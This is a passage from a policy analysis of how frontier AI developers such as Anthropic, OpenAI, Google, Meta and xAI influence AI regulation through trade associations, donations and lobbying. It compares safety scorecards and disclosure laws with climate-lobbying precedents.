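In September 2026 Anthropic had the kind of conflict with a trade association that led Shell to leave AFPM. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), based in Washington, urged Congress to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill. One would have given Congress time to review licences for selling sensitive chips to adversary countries, a second would have made companies track their AI chips, and the third would have pressed allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic supported all three and left ITI within days, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. According to ITI, Anthropic said it left because of the members' "broad consensus position" against the bills.

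Anthropic acted much faster than Shell, which took months to review its membership and then waited for it to run out. But Anthropic's decision was easier, because it buys chips rather than selling them and export controls mainly hinder its Chinese competitors. The rules it left over would cost Nvidia far more than Anthropic. Its departure was more like Apple leaving the Chamber of Commerce than an oil company leaving a refiners' association.

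Safety laws are a harder test because they bind Anthropic itself. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025, while the trade association TechNet opposed it unless it was amended, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. TechNet had earlier announced Anthropic as a member. The same split occurred in Illinois in May 2026 over SB 315, which requires large developers to have independent safety audits. Anthropic had suggested some of the amendments, but TechNet's representative objected to the audits in committee, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. OpenAI, which TechNet had also announced as a member, endorsed the bill too. The announcements do not prove that either company was still paying dues, which a review would settle.

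Google is a better example of what reviews are for. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which Google supports, opposed SB 315, as did the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Google and Amazon were members of Chamber of Progress. NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that no recognised standards or certified auditors existed for the audits the bill requires. The NYU centre replied that the audit duty does not begin until 2028, which leaves time to develop both. Google, Meta and xAI did not respond when reporters asked about the bill, according to a news report reposted on longform.social.

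A reviewer using Shell's method can find a mismatch between a company and its trade association only if the company has taken a position on the issue. Google could therefore list CCIA, note that Google itself had said nothing about SB 315, and report no conflict, even though its dues would have helped pay for CCIA's opposition to the bill. Shell had much less room to avoid reporting conflicts this way because it had endorsed the Paris Agreement, which applied to most of the climate policies its associations opposed.

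### Whether having few firms helps

With so few developers, outsiders can often see where each one stands without a review. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed Illinois SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for some disasters, including those that killed 100 or more people. After employees objected, OpenAI dropped its support and backed SB 315 instead. In September Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations of models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

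The effect of leaving on the associations is less encouraging. ITI lost a prominent member in Anthropic, but it repeated its opposition to the chip bills in its reply and still had Google, OpenAI and Nvidia as members. An association that loses its only dissenter can more truthfully claim that its members agree. Leaving does show legislators that the industry is divided, but Anthropic could also tell them that directly through its lobbyists in both chambers of Congress.

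Developers this large can also start their own groups. In July 2023 Microsoft, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, a trade organisation meant to help shape rules for AI (Fortune, 2023). A membership review would rarely find a conflict between such a group's positions and those of its founding companies, because the companies largely decide what the group stands for. A membership review would not cover Leading the Future, whose founding donors include people who run or invest in AI companies, because the companies are not members.

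Concentration also puts large sums in the hands of a few individuals. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee (Shultz, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, 2026). Days before the November election, Anthropic gave $900,000 to California Democratic Party committees and efforts to increase turnout (Attack of the Fanboy, *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, gave more than $445 million over the election cycle (The Straits Times, *US midterms*). A review of SpaceX's memberships would not cover Musk's donations, and nobody could say how much of that money he meant to affect AI policy.

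Because there are few AI developers, their public positions are easier to follow, but their trade association memberships are a poorer guide to their influence. A utility that wanted to weaken a climate law usually worked with its trade association. An AI developer can send its own lobbyists, its chief executive can call a cabinet secretary, and its president can pay for a super PAC.

### A review that would fit

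An investor who asked an AI developer for a review like Shell's would get an accurate report that omitted most of the company's spending on political influence. The request would also need to cover channels other than trade associations and ask the company to state clearly what it cannot or will not report.

| Channel | What the company can report | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Trade associations and forums | Each membership, the dues, joining and leaving dates, and any seat on the group's board | Arguments among members about the group's position |
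| Its own lobbyists | Its position on each major AI safety bill, and draft legislation it gave to officials | Private conversations |
| Executives' meetings | The senior officials they met, and the subject | What they said |
| Company money | Gifts to parties, super PACs and advocacy non-profits, and any employee-funded committee | How a non-profit spends the money |
| Executives' own money | Large gifts to groups that work on AI policy | Gifts to non-profits that keep their donors secret, unless the executive agrees to reveal them |
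| Investors' money | Nothing, unless the company arranged it | Most of the investor's reasons |

Executives will object most to reporting their own donations, since they have the same right to support candidates as anyone else, but a board can ask for a report without restricting anyone's giving. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that works on corporate political spending, told Inc. (2026) that contributions by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company". He wants boards to consider the damage to the company's reputation. Much of the information is already public. Super PACs name their donors in federal filings, and Shultz found Brown's gift to Blackburn in a state database, because federal records don't cover races for governor.

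The review should include only donations that concern AI policy. That covers a gift to Leading the Future, which exists to influence AI law, but not an executive's gift to a local school board candidate. Brown's $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund is less clear. The simplest way to handle such cases is to report large gifts to party super PACs without claiming that they were about AI.

The review also needs a limit on the number of bills. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many had nothing to do with the most capable models. A company could reasonably review only bills on safety testing, audits, incident reporting or liability for frontier AI, along with any federal bill that would override state laws on those subjects. That would probably leave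 a few dozen bills at most.

Whenever one of its associations lobbies on a bill within that limit, the company should have to state whether it supports the bill, opposes it, or agrees with only parts of it. If it declined to answer, the reviewer would record the association's position as the company's own, because the company is paying for that position and could disown it in one published sentence. It would also be harder to use Shell's "some misalignment" category to play down a conflict, because an association's opposition to a bill that the company supports would count as material misalignment. The company would then have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to change the association's position, publicly dissent or leave. An outside firm, not the company, should judge how closely each association aligns with the company.

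Such a review would probably reveal the least at Meta, whose leaders and associations already agree, and the most at Google. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan published a plan to change the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on developers of the largest models, so that states could keep stricter laws of their own. CCIA has spent years arguing for a single national standard. Under the rule on silence, Google would have to choose between letting CCIA argue against Trahan's change, as it let others argue against New York's RAISE Act, and saying whether it would accept a federal minimum that states may exceed.

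## Public scorecards and the missing policy target

An outside group can compare a company's lobbying with a standard and publish a grade, even if the company refuses to review its trade associations or a founder with enough votes defeats every shareholder resolution for a review. The group can do this without owning shares or getting help from the company, but it needs public evidence of what the company asked lawmakers for, a benchmark for judging that evidence, and an audience whose opinion matters to the company. There is plenty of public evidence of what AI developers have asked for, but a benchmark is harder to find.

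### How InfluenceMap grades climate lobbying

The research group InfluenceMap built the usual model for scoring corporate climate lobbying. Its analysts read consultation responses, company reports, social media, press coverage and executives' statements, and score the evidence from −2 to +2, according to InfluenceMap's *Corporate Lobbying Reviews Methodology* (2024). In its scoring guide, a statement supporting a renewable energy law earns +1, and a letter to a policymaker supporting emissions standards earns +2. Support for emissions cuts on the timescale recommended by the IPCC, the UN body that reviews climate science, also earns +2. For Climate Action 100+, InfluenceMap (2024) combines a company's own record with that of its trade associations into a band from A+ to F. A score below 50% indicates obstruction, and one above 75% indicates broad support for policy in line with the Paris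 Agreement, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership. InfluenceMap measures how hard a company lobbies separately, and withholds the band if it finds too little evidence, according to its *About our Scores*.

### The lobbying indicator in the AI Safety Index

The closest equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One indicator, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", covers lobbying and draws on companies' public statements, consultation responses, testimony and work through trade associations.

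In 2025 the Future of Life Institute supported its entries mainly with links to press reports, letters to legislators, submissions to governments and posts on X. Several links carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so the researchers apparently used ChatGPT to find some of the evidence on OpenAI's lobbying. The evidence may still be sound, but anyone relying on a summary should check it against the original letter.

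The 2026 edition gives these positions on four state safety bills:

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Concerns, then cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Elon Musk supported it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | N/A | N/A | Opposed by trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | No public stance |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed | No public stance | Opposed by a trade group | No public stance | No public stance |
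| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed by a trade group | Opposed by a trade group | No public stance |

The companies that fought SB 1047 gave overlapping reasons. OpenAI argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation, and that the bill could endanger national security by driving advanced research abroad. Google objected to evaluations before release and to state oversight, which it said could fragment regulation. Meta called the risk assessments and licensing too broad. Musk, who had warned about AI for years, said it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill.

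On the RAISE Act, no company in the table took a recorded position in its own name. The institute wrote that Meta opposed the Act "through multiple affiliated groups", but that "industry groups with ties to Google" opposed it, although two of the groups, Tech:NYC and CCIA, are the same in both cases. Similarly, the institute listed TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google but not under Anthropic or OpenAI, although TechNet had announced both as members. InfluenceMap avoids this problem by scoring every company's trade associations separately from the company. The "N/A" for Anthropic and OpenAI on the RAISE Act could mean either that they took no position or that the researchers found none.

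The evidence sheet lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, but the expert reviewers criticised the company for opposing the bill. Both may rest on the same letter, in which OpenAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to align the state with federal and global frameworks instead of adding its own requirements. The letter can fairly be read as opposition, but careful scorers could disagree. InfluenceMap publishes rules meant to produce the same result whoever does the scoring, while the institute lets each expert decide how to weigh the evidence.

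### How little lobbying counts towards the grade

The institute publishes no separate grade for lobbying. Its lobbying indicator is one of ten under Information Sharing, which is one of six subject grades averaged into the overall score. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, lobbying would make up about 1.7% of a company's overall score. Going from the worst possible mark on lobbying to the best would then add 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, compared with Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

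Google's marks show that an average can hide a company's conduct on policy. Its Information Sharing grade rose from C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B- in the July 2026 edition. Between the two editions, CCIA opposed SB 315, and the July reviewers described Google as "largely uncooperative on policy". The panel had also gained a member, so the grades are not strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only the letters would conclude that Google's public conduct had improved.

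The written findings are more useful than the grades. In July the Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. At xAI the mismatch is mostly a matter of silence. Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but the company took no public position on three of the four bills.

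The new edition also weakens the view that Meta has no gap between what it says and what it lobbies for. Yann LeCun has left, and Meta's updated safety framework covers catastrophic risks more fully. Before becoming Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang co-wrote a paper warning that rogue actors could use superintelligence to engineer bioweapons. If Meta's leaders keep acknowledging such risks while CCIA opposes bills like SB 315, Meta will have the same kind of gap as Google.

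### Objections to the scorer

The most serious complaint is that campaigners do the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that he wanted "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it.

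These views affect the grades. To earn an A for Information Sharing, a company should advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards", while one with mixed or neutral positions on regulation gets a C. One of the ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, even if its lobbying matches its own statements.

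A campaigner can still report a lobbying position accurately, and employees of any listed company can check its entry and ask for a correction. The institute's history does not suggest favouritism. Musk was an early supporter, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), but xAI still received a failing grade in 2026. The bias matters more when the scorer decides whether a position deserves a good or bad mark.

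Developers have mostly not responded on lobbying. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed to their safety research and governance work, and xAI sent "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic reply. The French developer Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models customers can download and adapt. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals. If he is right, a scorecard that rewards support for regulation may be rewarding lobbying it should expose.

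Scorecards also favour companies that publish a lot. EleutherAI, a research group, made this complaint about the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by academic researchers. GPT-4 received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it built the model. A lobbying scorecard similarly counts public endorsements but misses private conversations. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for instance, would have been missing from every scorecard if someone had not leaked it.

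### Why climate scorers had a target

InfluenceMap could take its benchmark from the Paris Agreement and from the IPCC's reviews of how fast emissions must fall to meet the Agreement's goals. The Agreement does not specify whether a carbon price is better than emissions standards, and economists disagree about it. But analysts can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide each would avoid, and a company that opposes both has to explain how emissions will fall instead.

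AI policy has no unit like climate policy's tonne of emissions. Nobody can calculate how far SB 1047 would have reduced the chance of a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened and researchers cannot compare places with and without the law. This lack of past harm leaves scorers without the evidence to settle three separate arguments, and it also causes problems in court, for different reasons.

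People disagree first about how likely the harm is. In 2024 Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, and a critic quoted by The Independent said that companies admit to a one-in-ten to one-in-three risk of losing control. Mensch calls the discussion "ill defined" and says little scientific evidence supports it. Musk and Mensch both run AI companies, but independent researchers are divided too.

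They also disagree about timing. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years has a strong reason to want rules now, even clumsy ones, while someone who expects them in thirty years can reasonably wait for better evidence about what to regulate.

The disagreement over which rules would help is the hardest for a scorer to handle, because it also divides people who take the danger seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind today's models, supported SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who favours AI governance, opposed it because she thought it would harm academic and open research.

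A company can therefore fear AI and honestly oppose a safety bill. OpenAI's argument about research moving abroad is an example. If strict rules in California shifted the most advanced work to less careful developers in other countries, the bill would increase the risk it was meant to reduce. But a company can make this argument against almost any bill, so a scorer should ask what the company would support instead and look at its record over several bills. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed SB 315, which requires audits, in 2026. This suggests that it did not oppose every state safety law. Google has no recorded endorsement of any of the four bills.

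### Three substitutes, tested on SB 1047

Without an agreed target, a scorer could judge a company by its published statements, its positions on a list of bills, or a review of expert opinion. SB 1047 is a useful test because all five large American developers, or their leaders, took a position on it.

A company's lobbying can be compared with its own public statements. In 2023 Sam Altman urged senators to require federal licensing and outside audits of AI developers. A year later OpenAI objected to a state bill, SB 1047, partly because it required outside evaluations. Altman had asked for federal rules, which explains some of the difference, but not why OpenAI objected to the evaluations themselves, if the institute has summarised its argument correctly. Google's lobbying fitted Sundar Pichai's statements but not those of Demis Hassabis, who had said in 2023 that the world should take AI's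 risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change", and that it could not risk the same delay. Meta's lobbying was consistent with its leaders' statements, which had played down extreme risks.

This benchmark doesn't require the scorer to have a view about AI risk, which answers the complaint about campaigners. But companies can score better by saying less. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's earlier opposition to SB 1047 looks reasonable when measured against that statement. The scorer should therefore use what the company was saying when it lobbied, and count any later softening as a change of position that the company has to explain.

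Scoring companies on a list of named bills is the easiest method to check, and a company cannot improve its mark by keeping quiet about risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta would fail on SB 1047. Anthropic would pass or get half marks, depending on whether the scorer counts its early objections. Musk's support would count for xAI only if the scorer treats a chief executive's post on X as the company's position.

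The weakness of a scorecard is that whoever picks the bills also decides who fails. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. A scorecard that treated opposition to SB 1047 as proof of bad faith would therefore fail the governor who signed the first American law of its kind. Scorecards work better when they include several bills of different strictness.

The obvious expert source for a policy target is the International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review that Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to. It is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. But it summarises evidence and deliberately recommends no particular laws, and it describes wide disagreement over how likely humans are to lose control of AI. It also appeared after the fight over SB 1047, although an interim version from 2024 did not recommend laws either.

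A scorer could still use the review to check factual claims companies make while lobbying. For example, a developer that told legislators there was no reason to think AI could help people build biological weapons would have to answer the evidence the experts collected. But the review provides no basis for judging whether a company should have supported SB 1047.

| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
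|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own statements | Fell short on the original bill, consistent on the amended one | Inconsistent | Inconsistent with Hassabis, consistent with Pichai | Consistent | Consistent with Musk's warnings |
| Named bill | Pass or half marks | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass, if Musk's view counts |
| Expert review | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

Meta gets a different verdict from each benchmark, although it made the same argument about the same bill throughout. Averaging the verdicts into one letter grade would hide the disagreement. A better scorecard would publish each company's position on every listed bill beside the statements its leaders made at the time. Readers who think a bill was bad could ignore the companies' positions on it and still learn something from the statements.

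A narrower target than the Paris goals might also win agreement sooner. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating" transparency measures. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both support a law that requires developers to report serious incidents, because the reports would help show who is right. Scorers could grade companies on whether they support at least this kind of law. This score would not cover their positions on liability or limits on training, which they fight harder.

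### Who would act on a score

InfluenceMap writes mainly for institutional investors, who can vote and file resolutions. These investors have no decisive vote at most frontier AI developers, so a scorecard of those developers needs other readers.

Business customers seem the least likely. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, suggests that buyers use the transparency index to ask suppliers how they trained a model and how they handle users' data. A law firm choosing software to summarise contracts has a direct interest in those questions, but little reason to care what the supplier thinks of the RAISE Act. Governments may be an exception, since they both buy AI and write the rules for it.

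Recruits have more influence, because developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers. An applicant with two offers could compare the companies' records on the four bills in a minute. Many will care more about high pay than about lobbying, but some chose AI safety as a career, and OpenAI has already changed its position on an Illinois liability bill after its staff objected.

Journalists cover scorecards. The Future of Life Institute lists Reuters, the Financial Times and The New York Times among the outlets that covered the previous edition of its AI Safety Index. Coverage of a specific fact may achieve more than coverage of a grade. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after reporters revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

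Tegmark told Axios that the index is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half now answer the institute's survey. He had earlier told Kulp that Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy. But the number of companies answering the survey was five in both December and July, as Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Over the same period, Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66 and Google DeepMind's from 2.08 to 2.01, and the reviewers complained that four companies had weakened their promises to pause dangerous work. The average score on the transparency index also fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, although its researchers had changed the criteria and added companies.

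Legislators are the most promising audience for scorecards because companies' lobbying is aimed at them. Suppose a developer's lobbyist tells a committee that the company supports sensible regulation but cannot accept this particular bill. A legislator with the company's record can ask which of the last four bills it supported and what it asked for instead. If the lobbyist has no answer, the argument loses force. The legislator can do this without a letter grade or a benchmark that everyone accepts, but she needs a complete record, and a scorer can include only positions that companies have published or someone has leaked.

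## Lobbying disclosure laws

A scorer can use only what a company has published or someone has leaked, but a government can order the company to publish more. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires any organisation that employs its own lobbyists to register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on federal lobbying, according to *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, 2025). This applies whether the organisation has public shareholders, a controlling founder or no shareholders. Anthropic's registration dates from March 2024, more than two years before its listing, and OpenAI files the same quarterly form as Meta. Disclosure law is therefore the remedy least affected by who owns a developer.

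### Anthropic's report for April to June 2026

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter on 20 July. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying that quarter, according to Quartz (2026). The rest of the report has a section each on computers, science, defence, health care, consumer protection, energy and labour. Each section lists the issues Anthropic lobbied on, the parts of government it contacted and the lobbyists who did the work.

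The section on computers has 25 entries: nine broad topics, a Commerce Department rule on chip exports, the federal budget and 14 bills. Three of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, match the export measures over which Anthropic left the trade association ITI in September. Anthropic supported all three, but it wrote only "matters related to export controls" beside the MATCH Act, and a company trying to defeat the bill could have written the same. It wrote "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" beside the GUARD Act, which is about children's use of AI chatbots, and that could mean any part of the bill.

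Anthropic's lobbying disclosure does not name the most disputed question in AI policy, whether federal law should override state laws. The company may have discussed it under the entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a listed subject does not show whether a company supports or opposes any part of a bill.

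Anthropic listed the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the Commerce and Treasury departments as its contacts, but filers do not have to report which legislators or officials their lobbyists met, or when. They must name the lobbyists, and Anthropic named seven. New lobbyists must also disclose earlier government jobs. In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026) reported that Benjamin Merkel had been a presidential liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and that Justin Maturo had been a congressman's deputy chief of staff until January 2026.

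Most executives are not named as lobbyists in disclosure filings. The Lobbying Disclosure Act counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. In a quarter with 65 working days, that is 13 days. A chief executive could spend 12 days lobbying senators without being named, although the company's reported lobbying spending may include the cost of that time.

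Anthropic's report is more detailed than some. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in January for the last quarter of 2025, lists $890,000 in lobbying spending and four lobbyists. Under the computer category, OpenAI listed artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright. It named no bills, although the Act requires bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable". According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), OpenAI's subjects by the third quarter of 2026 included cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

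### What the totals count

Both companies have set a new record in each quarter of 2026. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group, gives OpenAI's first-quarter figure, and the others come from Anthropic's filing, Quartz and Infobae:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.20 million |
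| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |
| Nine months | $5.64 million | $3.75 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These sums are hard to compare. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Nvidia used a tax-code definition that also covers state and grassroots lobbying (Public Affairs Council, 2026). That makes its $2.15 million hard to compare with Anthropic's $2.11 million, but it does not explain the extra $1.7 million in POGO's total. POGO may have double-counted fees that outside lobbying firms report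 separately, since the companies' own totals already include them.

Every version of the total leaves out a good deal of influence. Paid grassroots campaigns, social media influencers, public relations and strategic advice from former legislators are largely exempt from disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026). Election money is recorded separately. Anthropic's employee-funded committee, AnthroPAC, registered with the Federal Election Commission in April 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that each employee may give up to $5,000 a year. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action totaled $40 million, seven times the lobbying spending it reported for the first nine months of the year.

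Lobbyists must also report certain political contributions twice a year, but the scope of this duty is disputed. In *Watchdog Calls on Congress to Clarify Lobbying Disclosure Rules* (2026), Campaign for Accountability complained that Meta and others had not reported large donations to organisations closely tied to President Trump, and asked Congress's officers to say whether lobbyists must disclose them.

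Congress's audit office, the GAO, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists had documents to support the amounts in 94% of reports, and that 22% of reports may have omitted a lobbyist's former government post. The law does not require the GAO to check whether a company reported all its lobbying.

Even so, watchdogs can learn a lot from the reports. Public Citizen searched them for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers" and counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025. It could not have used the same reports to sort those people into supporters and opponents of regulation.

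### The EU Transparency Register

A company must join the EU Transparency Register before it can meet a European commissioner. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run the register under an agreement among themselves, so a company that stays out breaks no law but loses access to senior officials. Private and listed companies join on the same terms.

A registered company reports once a year its lobbying costs as a range, the number of people involved, the EU laws and policies it tries to influence, and the associations it belongs to. The costs are supposed to include grassroots campaigns and position papers, which an American company using the Act's own definition can mostly leave out. The Commission also publishes a record of senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, including the organisation and the subject, so a chief executive's meeting with those officials is disclosed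 even if the executive spends little of the year lobbying.

But the register does not require a company to disclose what it asked for. In June 2023 Time magazine published a paper, obtained through a freedom of information request, that OpenAI had given European officials the previous year. OpenAI argued in it that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the draft AI Act. Altman had spent the weeks before publication touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation. An entry in the register would have shown at most that OpenAI was lobbying on the AI Act.

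### The European standard that asks for positions

Europe's sustainability reporting rules go further. Under G1-5, a requirement in the first version of the standards, which the Commission adopted in 2023, a company had to report who on its board oversaw lobbying, how much it gave in political contributions, the main topics it lobbied on and, briefly, its main positions on them. The accompanying guidance told companies to consider whether their lobbying matched their public statements on the same subjects, which is very close to asking them to report any gap between the two.

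However, a company has to report on a topic only if its own assessment finds the topic material. The EU then narrowed the rules to simplify regulation. From the 2027 financial year, they cover EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, proposed in December 2025 to cut the mandatory items by more than half but keep lobbying as a subject. The Commission decides the final wording.

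Size determines who must report, so a private company such as Mistral would have to report once it passed both thresholds. Parent companies outside the EU must report from the 2028 financial year if they have more than €450 million of turnover in the EU for two years running and a subsidiary or branch there with more than €200 million. Google and Meta, which run their European businesses through Irish subsidiaries, easily exceed both figures. At its sales rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would exceed the €450 million figure if as little as 2% of its revenue came from the EU. OpenAI probably exceeds it too.

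These rules may still never require developers to state their positions. Groups based outside the EU report under a separate standard, which may require less disclosure about lobbying than G1-5 does. Even under G1-5, a developer could report a "main position" in favour of responsible regulation and leave out its opposition to a particular bill.

### What the state AI laws ask

American states have written the only laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover safety plans, incidents and audits, and SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. None of the three requires developers to disclose their policy advocacy, even lobbying to repeal the laws themselves.

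A state legislature could require AI developers to list their lobbying positions in the documents they must already publish. That would cover the right companies, but a federal law overriding state AI rules might cancel the requirement. Putting the requirement in state lobbying law would be safer, since that law applies to every industry and doesn't regulate how companies build AI.

### Reporting positions as well as sums

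Massachusetts already requires lobbyists to report their client's position on each bill, and Colorado has a similar rule. Iowa's lobbyists declare on the legislature's website whether they are for, against or undecided on a bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disagreed in September over a Massachusetts proposal for independent model evaluations. If they used lobbyists on it, the state's records should show their differing positions.

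At the federal level, Senator Elizabeth Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act of 2018, which Congress did not pass, would have made lobbyists disclose their meetings with officials and the documents they gave them. The strongest proposal combines her idea with the Massachusetts rule. For each bill it listed, a company would state whether it supported the bill, opposed it or wanted changes, describe any changes in a sentence, and attach the text it had given to officials. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have had to add a few words to each of 14 entries, and its draft federal bill would have become public within four months without a leak.

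Companies would object that disclosure rules compel them to speak. American courts have generally accepted lobbying disclosure. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier law in 1954, but read it as applying mainly to direct pressure on Congress, and a federal appeals court upheld part of the current Act in 2009. In 2021, however, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, partly because California collected far more than it used. A rule on positions is easier to defend, because the company would publish only what it had already told officials. The duty to attach documents is more vulnerable, because legislators and companies might stop exchanging early drafts if each became public. The rule should probably cover only text that a company formally proposes.

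The work of complying is a weaker objection. Of the 95 lobbyists who answered the GAO's question, 85 found the current reports very or somewhat easy to complete, though the GAO warns that these answers don't represent all lobbyists. Attaching documents would take more work than filling in the present form, but a company that employs seven lobbyists could manage it.

The most serious objection is vagueness. A company could write "seeking amendments" beside every bill, as Anthropic could fairly have done for much of the fight over SB 1047. The attached text would show whether it wanted to fix the bill or gut it, but only if the company had put its request in writing. It could also leave the lobbying to a trade association. Under the present guidance, an association must name a member only if the member pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards its lobbying and actively helps direct it. Google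 would not appear in CCIA's reports unless it helped plan the lobbying, and only a voluntary membership review would fill the gap.

### Whether disclosure changed climate lobbying

Oil companies and utilities had been filing federal lobbying reports for more than a decade when Congress took up the Waxman-Markey climate bill in 2009. The bill passed the House but not the Senate. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, used the reports to measure what companies spent lobbying on the bill. The reports did not show which side a company took, so Meng and Rode inferred from share prices which companies expected to gain or lose. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The estimate depends on that inference, but reporting the sums clearly did not keep companies from opposing the bill.

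Requiring lobbyists to report their positions did not stop opposition either. *Who delays climate action?* (Culhane, Hall and Roberts, 2021) used Massachusetts records to study who fought clean energy bills between 2013 and 2018. Utilities and other industries opposed the bills even though their lobbyists had to report it. Opposition was easier to identify than in Meng and Rode's study because the filings recorded it directly.

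Voluntary disclosure has a slightly better record, but mostly where investors were ready to act on it. Reviews led Shell and BP, but not Chevron, to leave an association. A law could require every AI developer to report its positions, but a developer that reported opposing every safety bill would face no consequences until someone with influence over it objected.

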